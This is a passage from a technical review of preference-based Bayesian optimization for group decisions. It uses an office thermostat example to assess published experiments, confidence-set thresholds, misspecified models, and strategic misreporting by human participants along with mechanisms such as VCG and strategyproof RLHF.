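POP-BO has the best average in every row, but some of the leads are tiny. Based on the published standard deviations, it beats its closest rival by more than two standard errors only on Beale and Levy13. The Levy13 result is uncertain because the published standard deviations for qEUBO and dueling Thompson sampling are identical in all seven rows, which looks like a copying error. On Eggholder and the Hölder table, POP-BO still fell short of the optimum by more than one standard deviation of the function after 30 questions.

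These recommendations also came from the peak of the best-fitting function, so the table doesn't test the rule with a guarantee.

In a thermal-comfort experiment, the learner adjusted air temperature and air speed for one occupant over 80 steps. The occupant's utility came from the Predicted Mean Vote, a standard formula for how warm or cold people feel on average. Over 30 simulations, qEUBO again found a slightly better final setting than POP-BO but had almost twice the cumulative regret. POP-BO therefore seems the better choice if Ana has to sit in the room during the trial, but qEUBO may be better if she can judge the settings quickly and only the final one matters.

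Xu and colleagues also plot POP-BO's regret on logarithmic axes and take the slope, which is close to ¾, as confirmation of their $T^{3/4}$ bound. Forty steps can't confirm the bound, because a learner whose regret grew by one unit in each of the first 16 steps and then stopped growing would also have an average slope of 0.75 over 40 steps.

### Thousands of questions

Pásztor and colleagues ran much longer tests, with 2,000 questions and 20 random seeds. They gave every algorithm the same logistic confidence intervals, so only the rules for choosing questions differed. One of these algorithms, MultiSBM, compares each new option with the previous one and is therefore equivalent to POP-BO with different confidence sets. The table shows cumulative regret, measured in probabilities, with standard errors.

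| Utility function | MaxMinLCB | POP-BO's query rule | Lower regret | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | MaxMinLCB | 4.4 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | MaxMinLCB | 3.1 |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | MaxMinLCB | 1.0 |
| Yelp restaurants | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | MaxMinLCB | 0.7 |
| Hölder table | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | POP-BO's rule | 0.2 |
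| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | POP-BO's rule | 0.3 |
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | POP-BO's rule | 0.8 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | POP-BO's rule | 2.2 |

MaxMinLCB wins four comparisons against this rival and loses four, although Pásztor and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the other algorithms. Its clear wins are on Ackley and Eggholder, which have many local peaks. For a smooth utility function like Ana's, comparing each new temperature with yesterday's is probably just as good and easier to compute. The near-tie also fits the earlier conclusion that the gap between the two published regret bounds comes from the confidence sets, not the query rules.

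A separate experiment compared ways of building confidence intervals when the agent gives yes-or-no answers about single options. Logistic intervals led to less regret than least-squares intervals on four of seven functions, including Ackley (24 against 96), and more regret on the other three, including Michalewicz (284 against 175). The experiment didn't record how often the intervals contained the true value.

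The Yelp experiment is the closest of these to real preferences. It covers 275 restaurants in Philadelphia and 20 users, whose ratings from 1 to 5 serve as their utilities. The 5,500 pairs of user and restaurant have only 2,563 reviews, so an algorithm filled in the missing ratings. Each restaurant is described to the learner by 32 numbers computed from the text of these same reviews. The descriptions therefore include the users' own opinions, which wouldn't be true for a new customer. The experiment treats each user separately, so it doesn't involve a group decision.

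Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB, their only baseline, on the same restaurant data, the Ackley function, and functions built from squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. MR-LPF had lower average regret over 60 runs in every test. Its regret stays roughly constant during each round and drops sharply at the end, when the learner eliminates poor options. A person using it would therefore get bad suggestions throughout the first round.

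These results suggest that asking in rounds works well, but they don't confirm the theorem behind MR-LPF. Even for a case as small as the thermostat, the theorem applies only after more than a trillion queries.

### Simulated groups

Of the four papers, only the one by Adachi and colleagues tests decisions for several agents. They report ten tasks, four of which they call real-world. The other six vary the aggregation rule or the influence matrix in an artificial problem. Each run started with votes on five random pairs, and they repeated every experiment ten times.

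| Task | Where the agents' utilities come from | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal comfort, three office workers | A comfort simulator, with different clothing and activity for each worker | $\rho=0.1$ |
| Team building, four workers | Formulas for skill diversity and compatibility, applied to random data | $\rho=0.1$ |
| Choice of hotel, three colleagues | Formulas based on price and reviews, applied to real hotels in New Zealand | $\rho=0.5$ |
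| Energy trading, three firms | How much each firm's model would learn from data at a location, based on real British demand | $\rho=0.5$ |

With three agents, $\rho=0.1$ gives the worst-off agent 90% of the weight, so the first two tasks come close to the minimum rule. The hotel and electricity demand data are real, but the preferences are synthetic. For instance, the utility of the colleague who likes luxury is half price and half review rank. The researchers also wrote the influence matrices by hand and generated public votes from exactly the model that the learner assumes.

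Most of the baselines are versions of Social Bayesian Optimization with one part removed. The *known-A* baseline is given the influence matrix and uses only public votes. The *single-agent* baseline ignores the differences between agents, and the *independent* baseline assumes that public and private utilities are unrelated. On the four real-world tasks, Social Bayesian Optimization had the lowest regret and used fewer private votes than any baseline except known-A, which uses none.

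The comparison with the independent baseline matters most, because the regret theorem doesn't show that modelling the influence reduces the number of private votes needed. The experiment shows that the model helps when it is correct.

Social Bayesian Optimization even beat the known-A baseline under the minimum rule in the artificial problem. Adachi and colleagues explain that their method uses private as well as public votes, so it has more data early on. A more specific reason may be that the follower's private utility is hard to estimate from public votes. The influencer's row of the influence matrix is $(0.9,0.1)$ and the follower's is $(0.6,0.4)$, so the follower's private utility is $3v_2-2v_1$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two public utilities. If the errors in $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent and equally large, the known-A learner needs 13 times as many public votes as private ones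 to estimate the follower's utility equally well, but only 3.8 times as many for the average utility. The minimum rule depends on the follower's utility whenever the follower is worst off, and private votes measure that utility directly. In the thermal-comfort task, the ratio of public to private votes needed for the second worker's utility is 48.

When $A$ has no inverse, the known-$A$ baseline does worst, because even perfect public votes wouldn't reveal the private utilities. A fairer test of the value of knowing $A$ would let this baseline use some private votes too.

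Adachi and colleagues also tested a version in which agents report numerical utilities. A standard joint model often did worse with both public and private reports than with private reports alone, because it misrepresented how the two kinds of report were related.

The results under the minimum rule need one more check, because the level of each agent's estimated utility comes from the kernel and not from the votes. This may matter less in the thermal-comfort task, where every worker's utility has a maximum of zero. One test would be to add 2 to one worker's utility everywhere and rerun the program with the same random numbers. The votes and the learner's choices would stay the same, but the best option under the minimum rule could change, and the regret would show how much the original result depended on a fortunate choice of level.

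### The thresholds in the theorems and in the software

The programs use much smaller confidence sets than the theorems require. Xu and colleagues set the log-likelihood threshold to $\beta_t=\sqrt t$, which is 5.5 after 30 answers. With $\delta=0.05$ and the $B=6$ they use for their test functions, their theorem requires a threshold of at least 596. The log-likelihoods of two functions in the ball can differ by at most 360 after 30 answers, so this threshold would not rule out any function. The answers would therefore have no effect on the proven version of POP-BO, and on the thermostat it would switch between 18 and 26 °C for the whole experiment.

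The threshold derived above by averaging over functions is much lower, but with $B=6$ its first two terms alone add up to 21. For smooth kernels, this threshold grows more slowly than $\sqrt t$, so the confidence sets in the software would eventually be large enough for the proof to apply, but runs of 30 to 80 steps end well before that.

Pásztor and colleagues set the multiplier of their confidence interval to 1 in the runs with single options, and apparently kept it for comparisons. With $B=2$, $\lambda=1$ and their $\delta=0.1$, their formula gives a multiplier of at least 5.3, even with no information gain. Their version of MaxMinLCB also chose from all options, although the regret proof requires choosing only from the plausible ones. Adachi and colleagues start tuning their threshold at 0.5.

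A confidence set with a small threshold may still be reliable, because the threshold required by the proofs may be larger than necessary. The table uses a standard large-sample approximation to give a rough estimate of how often the set would contain the true function at one fixed time. If the answers determine $d$ coefficients of the utility function, then twice the difference between the best log-likelihood and that of the true function approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.

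| Threshold | $d=1$ | $d=5$ | $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 4% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 | 84% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 5.5 | 99.9% | 95% | 64% |

So $\sqrt{30}$ could be about right for a simple function. With a constant threshold between 0.5 and 1, the set would usually contain the truth if the answers determine only one coefficient, but would miss it most of the time with five and almost always with ten. The threshold of Adachi and colleagues has to cover all the agents together, which makes $d$ larger still. The approximation ignores the norm bound, which makes the set more likely to contain the truth. It also ignores that the learner chooses its questions adaptively and needs the set to contain the truth in every round, both of which make success less likely.

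A learner can still do well with a confidence set that excludes the true function. To choose Ana's temperature, it only needs some function in the set that peaks near 20 °C, and a small set makes it explore a little. But if all the remaining functions peak at the same wrong temperature, the learner stops exploring. An average over 30 runs can hide a few such failures, so it would help if papers also reported the share of runs that ended far from the optimum.

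The experiments provide evidence that the query rules work in practice for simulated agents that follow the assumed model. They provide little evidence about the guarantees, because they don't run the algorithms the guarantees apply to.

### Testing the confidence sets

A direct test would take little compute, because checking whether the true function is in the set doesn't require a search. After each answer, the program would compute the log-likelihood of the true function and compare it with the best log-likelihood, which it computes anyway. With $\delta=0.05$, the true function should be outside the set at any point in at most 5% of the runs.

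Testing whether the confidence sets are too small takes more runs than the regret experiments used. If each run has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is 60% in ten runs and 21% in 30. With 1,000 runs we would expect 50 failures, and more than about 64 would be good evidence that the sets are too small.

The guarantee covers every function in the norm ball, so the test should include difficult ones, whose norm equals $B$ and which have narrow peaks where the learner is unlikely to query. Averaging over random draws from a Gaussian process would test only the Bayesian kind of guarantee. For a group, a run should count as a failure if any agent's function leaves its confidence set. The researchers should also count failures for each agent separately, in case most failures affect the person with unusual tastes.

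The test must also measure the size of the sets, since a set that contains the whole ball never fails. For the thermostat, a useful measure is the range the set allows for the group's average gain from moving from 22 to 20 °C. The researchers could then lower the threshold until 5% of the runs fail and measure the regret at that threshold. This would show how much regret comes with a reliable set, at least for the functions tested.

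Nobody knows a real person's true utility function, so the learner would have to test its confidence set by predicting answers. It could set aside 100 questions for each colleague and, before asking them, use the set to compute the lowest and highest probability that the colleague will choose the option the learner expects. If the set contains the colleague's utility function, the number of correct predictions should lie between the sum of the lowest probabilities and the sum of the highest ones, apart from random error with a standard deviation of at most 5. If Ana chooses the expected option 55 times when the lowest probabilities add up to 70, the set is wrong for her, even if regret was low in simulations.

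## Wrong models and strategic answers

A confidence set that fails such a test may rest on a wrong assumption. The learner has assumed a norm bound, a kernel, answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, fixed tastes and honest agents. Collecting more answers fixes few of the failures below unless the learner also changes its method.

| What is wrong | Do more answers help? | Can the answers reveal it? |
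|---|---|---|
| Norm bound too small | Only if the learner raises the bound | Yes, for options it has asked about |
| Kernel too smooth | Only if the learner shortens the length-scale | Yes, for options it has asked about |
| Preferences form a cycle | No | Yes |
| Agents get tired | No, and they may make it worse | Yes, with repeated questions |
| Tastes change | Only recent ones | Yes |
| Agents misreport consistently | No | No |

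As discussed earlier, an agent's own answers eventually correct a wrong similarity matrix if the matrix has full rank, and private votes can correct for social influence.

### A norm bound that is too small

If $\|u\|>B$, the true function is never in the confidence set, and the first step of the regret proof fails. This may do little harm for a single agent, because scaling down a utility function doesn't move its peak. For example, Ana's utility function multiplied by 1/2 has norm 1 and still peaks at 20 °C.

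A group can lose more when the bound is too small. Suppose Chloe feels twice as strongly as before, so that her utility has norm 4, but the learner keeps the bound $B=2$. If the fit halves her utility, the average rule sets the temperature to 21.6 °C, although the true average peaks at 24.0 °C. The group loses 0.22 a day because the bound reduces the influence of whoever has the strongest preferences.

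Xu and colleagues offer their rule of doubling $B$ as practical advice, without a proof or a definition of "low likelihood". The averaging argument gives a cutoff. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $\ell_t(u)$ never falls below $\ln\mathbb E_g[e^{\ell_t(g)}]-\ln(1/\delta)$, however large the norm of $u$. If the best function in the ball falls below this cutoff, the ball can't contain $u$, and the learner should double $B$. The cutoff doesn't depend on $B$, so the learner can repeat the test after each doubling without dividing $\delta$ among the tests. $B$ stays below twice the true norm unless the first guess was already that high.

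The test can be slow. With $B=0.5$, under any utility function in the ball, Ana would pick 20 over 22 °C at most 61% of the time, but she does so 69% of the time. If the learner asks only this question, it needs about 420 answers to reject the bound.

The test may also never reject a bound $B$ that is too small. For example, a utility function may be nearly flat except for a narrow peak at a setting the learner hasn't tried. Every answer then fits a smooth function well, so the learner never doubles $B$ and never looks for the peak. A valid test is therefore not enough to guarantee a regret bound for the doubling rule.

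### A kernel that is too smooth

For the squared-exponential kernel, assuming too long a length-scale can be worse than assuming too small a norm bound. Ana's utility function belongs to the kernel's space only if the length-scale is below 2.83 °C, by the formula given earlier for the norm of a bell curve. If a learner assumes 3 °C, the ball of radius $B$ will never include her exact utility function, however many times the learner doubles $B$, although a large enough ball contains close approximations to it.

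Practitioners usually estimate the length-scale from the answers, but Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) show in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* how this can fail. A typical draw from a Gaussian process varies at a similar rate everywhere, so a few observations in a smooth region suggest that the whole function is smooth. However, a function in the RKHS can be almost linear in one region and have a sharp peak in another.

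Their remedy is to distrust the estimate more and more. Starting from guesses $\ell_0$ and $B_0$, the learner uses

$$\ell_t=\frac{\ell_0}{g(t)},\qquad B_t=b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0,$$

where $g$ and $b$ grow slowly without limit and $d$ is the dimension of the options. Shortening the length-scale never removes a function from the space, but it can raise the function's norm, so $B_t$ has to grow too. Halving the thermostat's length-scale to 1 °C raises the norm of Ana's utility from 2 to 2.46. The lemma that Berkenkamp and colleagues use limits the increase to a factor of $g^{d/2}$, which here allows 2.83, so their factor $g^d$ is larger than necessary.

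In the regret bound, the learner may lose up to $2\|u\|$ per round until the ball has grown enough to contain $u$. After that, the usual GP-UCB argument applies, with a penalty for exploring a larger space than necessary. With $g(t)=b(t)=\ln t$, the first phase lasts about 8 rounds if the initial length-scale is twice the right one, and about 22,000 if it is ten times the right one. By round 22,000, one term of the bound is about 300 times larger because of the penalty, for a one-dimensional squared-exponential kernel. Growing the space faster shortens the first phase but increases the penalty.

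Setting the length-scale too short or the norm bound too large is safer than the reverse. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) points out that GP-UCB keeps a provable regret bound whenever the length-scale is at most the true one and the norm bound is large enough, though that regret bound may not be the best available.

These guarantees apply to numerical reports. For comparisons, a learner with a short list of candidate length-scales can include all of them in the average over functions and keep every function that passes for at least one candidate. Ten candidates add $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the threshold, and the set is valid if one of the candidates is right. This extends the confidence set but doesn't by itself give a regret bound.

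### Being slightly wrong everywhere

Sometimes no reasonable kernel is exactly right. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume only that some function $\tilde u$ in the ball lies within $\varepsilon$ of $u$ at every option. They add $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ to the multiplier of $s_{t-1}$ in GP-UCB, because errors of the same sign accumulate instead of averaging out. At an option with $t$ reports, $s$ is about $\sqrt{\lambda/t}$, so the interval widens by only about $\varepsilon$. The regret bound becomes

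$$R_T=O\big(B\sqrt{\gamma_TT}+\gamma_T\sqrt T+\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}\big).$$

The last term grows at least in proportion to $T$, so the average loss need not tend to zero. Bogunovic and Krause show that no algorithm can avoid a term of order $\varepsilon T$ in general. For example, if an agent's utility has a spike of height $\varepsilon$ at one of infinitely many options, the learner may never find it.

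The paper's first algorithm requires $\varepsilon$ as an input, but a second achieves the same bound, up to logarithmic factors, without it. Like MR-LPF, the second algorithm works in rounds and ends each one by eliminating options that look poor. It may eliminate the best option, but it keeps one that is nearly as good.

Both proofs use numerical reports. The averaged threshold gives a similar result for comparisons if the learner knows $\varepsilon$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that $u$ and $\tilde u$ give to the same answer. That answer multiplies the likelihood ratio of $u$ to $\tilde u$ by a factor with mean

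$$\frac{p^2}{q}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-q}\le e^{\varepsilon^2},$$

because the two utility differences are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart and the slope of the logistic function is at most ¼. By Ville's inequality, the log-likelihood of $\tilde u$ is then never more than $\varepsilon^2t+\ln(1/\delta)$ below that of $u$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Adding this amount to $\beta_t$ keeps $\tilde u$ in the set. The rest of the one-agent proof adds a term of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\kappa\gamma_T}$ to the regret.

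With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the term $\varepsilon^2t$ reaches 1 only after 400 answers. An office that asks a few dozen questions can probably ignore an error of this size.

### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley–Terry model implies that an agent who usually prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ also usually prefers $x$ to $z$. People can violate this, for example when they judge different pairs by different criteria.

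Suppose one agent picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each 80% of the time. If the learner asks the three questions equally often, the best fit gives all three options the same utility. The confidence set shrinks around this flat function as answers arrive, so the learner becomes certain that the agent is indifferent. Under the average rule, the agent then has no influence on the choice among the three.

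If the learner asks "$x$ or $y$?" three times as often as each other question, the fitted utilities are 0.36 for $x$, 0 for $z$ and $-0.36$ for $y$. The fit ranks $x$ first, although the agent picks $z$ over $x$ four times out of five. Asking "$y$ or $z$?" more often instead would have put $y$ first, so an algorithm that chooses its own questions can determine the ranking through how often it asks each one.

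The learner can detect the cycle with the same kind of test as for the norm bound, by comparing the best utility function with a model that has a separate probability for each question. If it asks each question equally often and $\delta=0.05$, detection takes about 40 answers.

A learner that detects the cycle still has to decide what to choose, and there is no best option against which to measure regret. It can use a lottery instead. If it picks each of the three options with probability one third, the agent prefers the result to any fixed option exactly half the time. To estimate cyclic preferences over a continuous range of options, the learner can replace the dueling kernel with $k(a,c)k(b,d)-k(a,d)k(b,c)$. Like the dueling kernel, it changes sign when the two options in a question are swapped, but it allows cycles.

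### Tired agents and changing tastes

Suppose that after an hour of questions Ana starts answering 30% of them at random. She then picks 20 over 22 °C 63% of the time instead of 69%, and the fitted utility difference falls from 0.79 to 0.54. The fit still ranks 20 °C above 22 °C, but Ana loses influence under the average rule, as any agent with noisier answers does.

With the same questions, the learner would need about 570 answers from Ana when fresh and 570 when tired to detect the change at two standard errors. With the easier question "20 or 26 °C?", it would need about 90 in each state, so occasional questions with obvious answers are a better check.

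A tired agent may also keep choosing whichever option comes first. If the learner always lists the new option before the previous one, every new option seems to be an improvement. Randomising the order turns this bias into ordinary noise.

A change in taste that shifts every option's utility equally doesn't affect comparisons. If Ana has a cold and every temperature feels worse by the same amount, the change cancels in $u(x)-u(x')$. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, use this cancellation to protect numerical reports from a bounded shift that may differ in every round but doesn't depend on the option chosen. They take reports on two options in random order and subtract one from the other. The regret grows more slowly than $T$ even if the shifts never stop.

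The cancellation fails when Ana's favourite temperature changes. Suppose she has answered "20 or 22 °C?" 200 times when her favourite changes from 20 to 23 °C. She now picks 20 °C 25% of the time, but a learner that counts all answers equally needs about 150 new answers before its estimate changes sign. If it keeps only the latest 50, it needs about 21.

A learner that keeps only the last 50 answers can never be more certain than 50 answers allow. Suppose utilities can drift by $v$ per round and the learner keeps the last $W$ answers. The drift causes an error of up to about $vW$, and noise causes an error of order $1/\sqrt W$. Balancing the two gives $W\approx v^{-2/3}$ and an average loss of order $v^{1/3}$, ignoring constants and the information gain. For $v=0.001$, that means keeping about 100 answers and losing about 0.1 per round indefinitely. If the learner can observe the cause of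 the drift, such as the weather, it can do better by making that an input to the utility function.

### An agent who knows the rule

So far the agents have answered as well as they could. Now suppose that Ana and Ben share the office without Chloe, and that Ana knows the learner uses the average rule. If both answer honestly, the learner chooses 21 °C, halfway between their favourites. Ana can instead answer every question as if her favourite were 18 °C. The learner then chooses her true favourite, 20 °C, because it is halfway between 18 and 22 °C.

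| | Temperature | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 21 °C | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Ana claims 18 °C | 20 °C | 2.00 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| Ana claims 18 °C, Ben claims 24 °C | 18.1 or 23.9 °C | 1.26 or 0.29 | 0.29 or 1.26 | 0.77 |

Ana gains 0.23 a day and Ben loses 0.55. If Ben exaggerates as well, the average of the reported utilities has two equal peaks, and both colleagues are worse off at either peak than if they had been honest.

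No test of the model can detect Ana's exaggeration. Her false utility function has norm 2, and her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they look like those of an honest person who likes 18 °C. More questions only make the learner more certain of the wrong function. Private votes don't help, because Ana can exaggerate in an interview too, although Adachi and colleagues assume that such votes reflect an agent's true utility.

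An agent could also exaggerate the strength of her preference by always naming the option she likes more, because the model treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preference. The norm bound limits this exaggeration, which is one reason not to set the bound too high.

### Charging for influence

One remedy for strategic answers is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the option with the highest total reported utility, then charges each agent the amount by which its presence lowers the total for everyone else.

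Without Ana, Ben would have 22 °C and a utility of 2. If she is honest, the group chooses 21 °C and Ben gets 1.77, so she pays the difference of 0.23 and keeps a net utility of 1.53. If she claims to prefer 18 °C, Ben gets 1.21 and she pays 0.79. Her net utility is then 1.21, so lying now leaves her 0.32 worse off.

These prices are differences between utilities, so preference comparisons could in principle determine them. But somebody must still decide how much money a unit of each person's utility is worth, which brings back the problem of comparing utilities between people.

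Ordinary VCG assumes that agents know their utilities. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, study agents who learn what an option is worth only by trying it and then report a noisy number, honestly or not. Their algorithm alternates between free trials of every option and periods when it chooses the option that looks best and charges estimated prices. Each charging period is longer than the last. With 81 thermostat settings, it would start with 81 days of free trials and then charge for 67 days.

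In the version that learns only from the free trials, an agent can gain at most order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds by misreporting, where $K$ is the number of rounds needed to try everything. This bound holds however the other agents behave. The average gain per round tends to zero, but cutting the bound on that average to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds. A second version learns from all reports and chooses better options, but its bound on the gain is $n$ times larger and holds only if the other agents stick to fixed reporting habits.

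The mechanism adds to regret even when everyone is honest. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the largest of three quantities must be at least of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case: the group's regret multiplied by $n$, the agents' total regret after payments, and the regret of whoever collects the money. To charge Ana correctly, the learner has to know what would be best without her, so it must keep trying options that the group as a whole wouldn't choose. These results assume numerical reports and a finite set of options.

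### Truthful answers without payments

An office is unlikely to charge its staff for heating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons without payments. It defines a method as strategyproof if no agent can raise its expected utility by answering as if it had different preferences, regardless of how the others answer.

They show that existing methods for learning from diverse feedback don't have this property. In one example, option $a$ has features $(0.5,0.5)$ and option $b$ has features $(0.75,0)$. Agent 1 values only the first feature and agent 2 only the second, so the total utility is 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$. If agent 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, the reported total for $a$ falls to 0.5, while the total for $b$ stays at 0.75. The learner then switches to $b$, and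 agent 1's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when $n$ agents have linear utilities and their preferences are otherwise unrestricted, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/n$ of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited answers. The proof turns the method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only strategyproof rules that follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

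The worst case can be far from typical. Letting a randomly drawn colleague choose the temperature is strategyproof. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, it achieves 85% of the best average utility, compared with one third in the worst case.

Their own method, the *pessimistic median*, is approximately strategyproof. It builds a confidence set for each agent's coefficients on $d$ known features, takes the median agent's coefficient for each feature, and chooses the option whose utility is highest in the worst case over all these sets. With $m$ answers per agent, nobody can gain more than order $\sqrt{d/m}$ by misreporting, multiplied by a factor that is small only if the agent's questions cover all the possible choices well. The loss in average utility is at most of order

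$$\sqrt{\frac dn}+n\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

with another coverage factor in the second term. More answers shrink the second term, but only more agents shrink the first. For three agents and two features the first term is 0.8 before constants, which promises little to a small group.

The first term assumes that the median coefficient approaches the average as the group grows, which some preferences prevent. If 60% of people have a coefficient of 0 and 40% have 1, the median stays at 0 and the average at 0.4, however large the group is. The learner must also be able to adjust each feature independently, which rules out the two-option example above. The comparisons are fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent who gives misleading answers to influence what the learner asks next.

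A simpler median rule works for the thermostat because each colleague has one favourite temperature and likes temperatures less the further they are from it. The learner estimates the three favourites and chooses the middle one, 22 °C. Ana can't lower it by claiming 18 °C, and claiming anything above 22 °C can only raise it. The group loses less than 0.01 a day compared with the average rule. The loss is larger when strength of preference matters, because the median ignores it. If Chloe really felt twice as strongly, the rule would still choose 22 °C, and the group would lose 0.17 a day.
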